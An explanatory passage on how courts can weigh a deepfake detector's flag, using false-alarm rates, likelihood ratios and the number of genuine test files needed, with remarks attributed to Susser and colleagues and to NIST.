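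Courts need error rates for files like the one in dispute. The weight of a flag is the share of fakes the detector flags divided by the share of genuine files it flags. If a detector flags 10% of unmarked fakes and 0.5% of genuine files, it is 20 times as likely to flag an unmarked fake as a genuine file. If it flagged 4.5% of genuine recordings of the disputed kind, it would be only about twice as likely. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.5%, an expert would need to test about 600 comparable genuine files without a single false alarm.

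The opposing side can challenge those figures. Susser and colleagues note that courts have experts and judges to help interpret statistical evidence, while classrooms have far less support. NIST suggests that detectors may suit trained analysts better than the general public, and recommends combining several kinds of safeguard where accuracy matters most.
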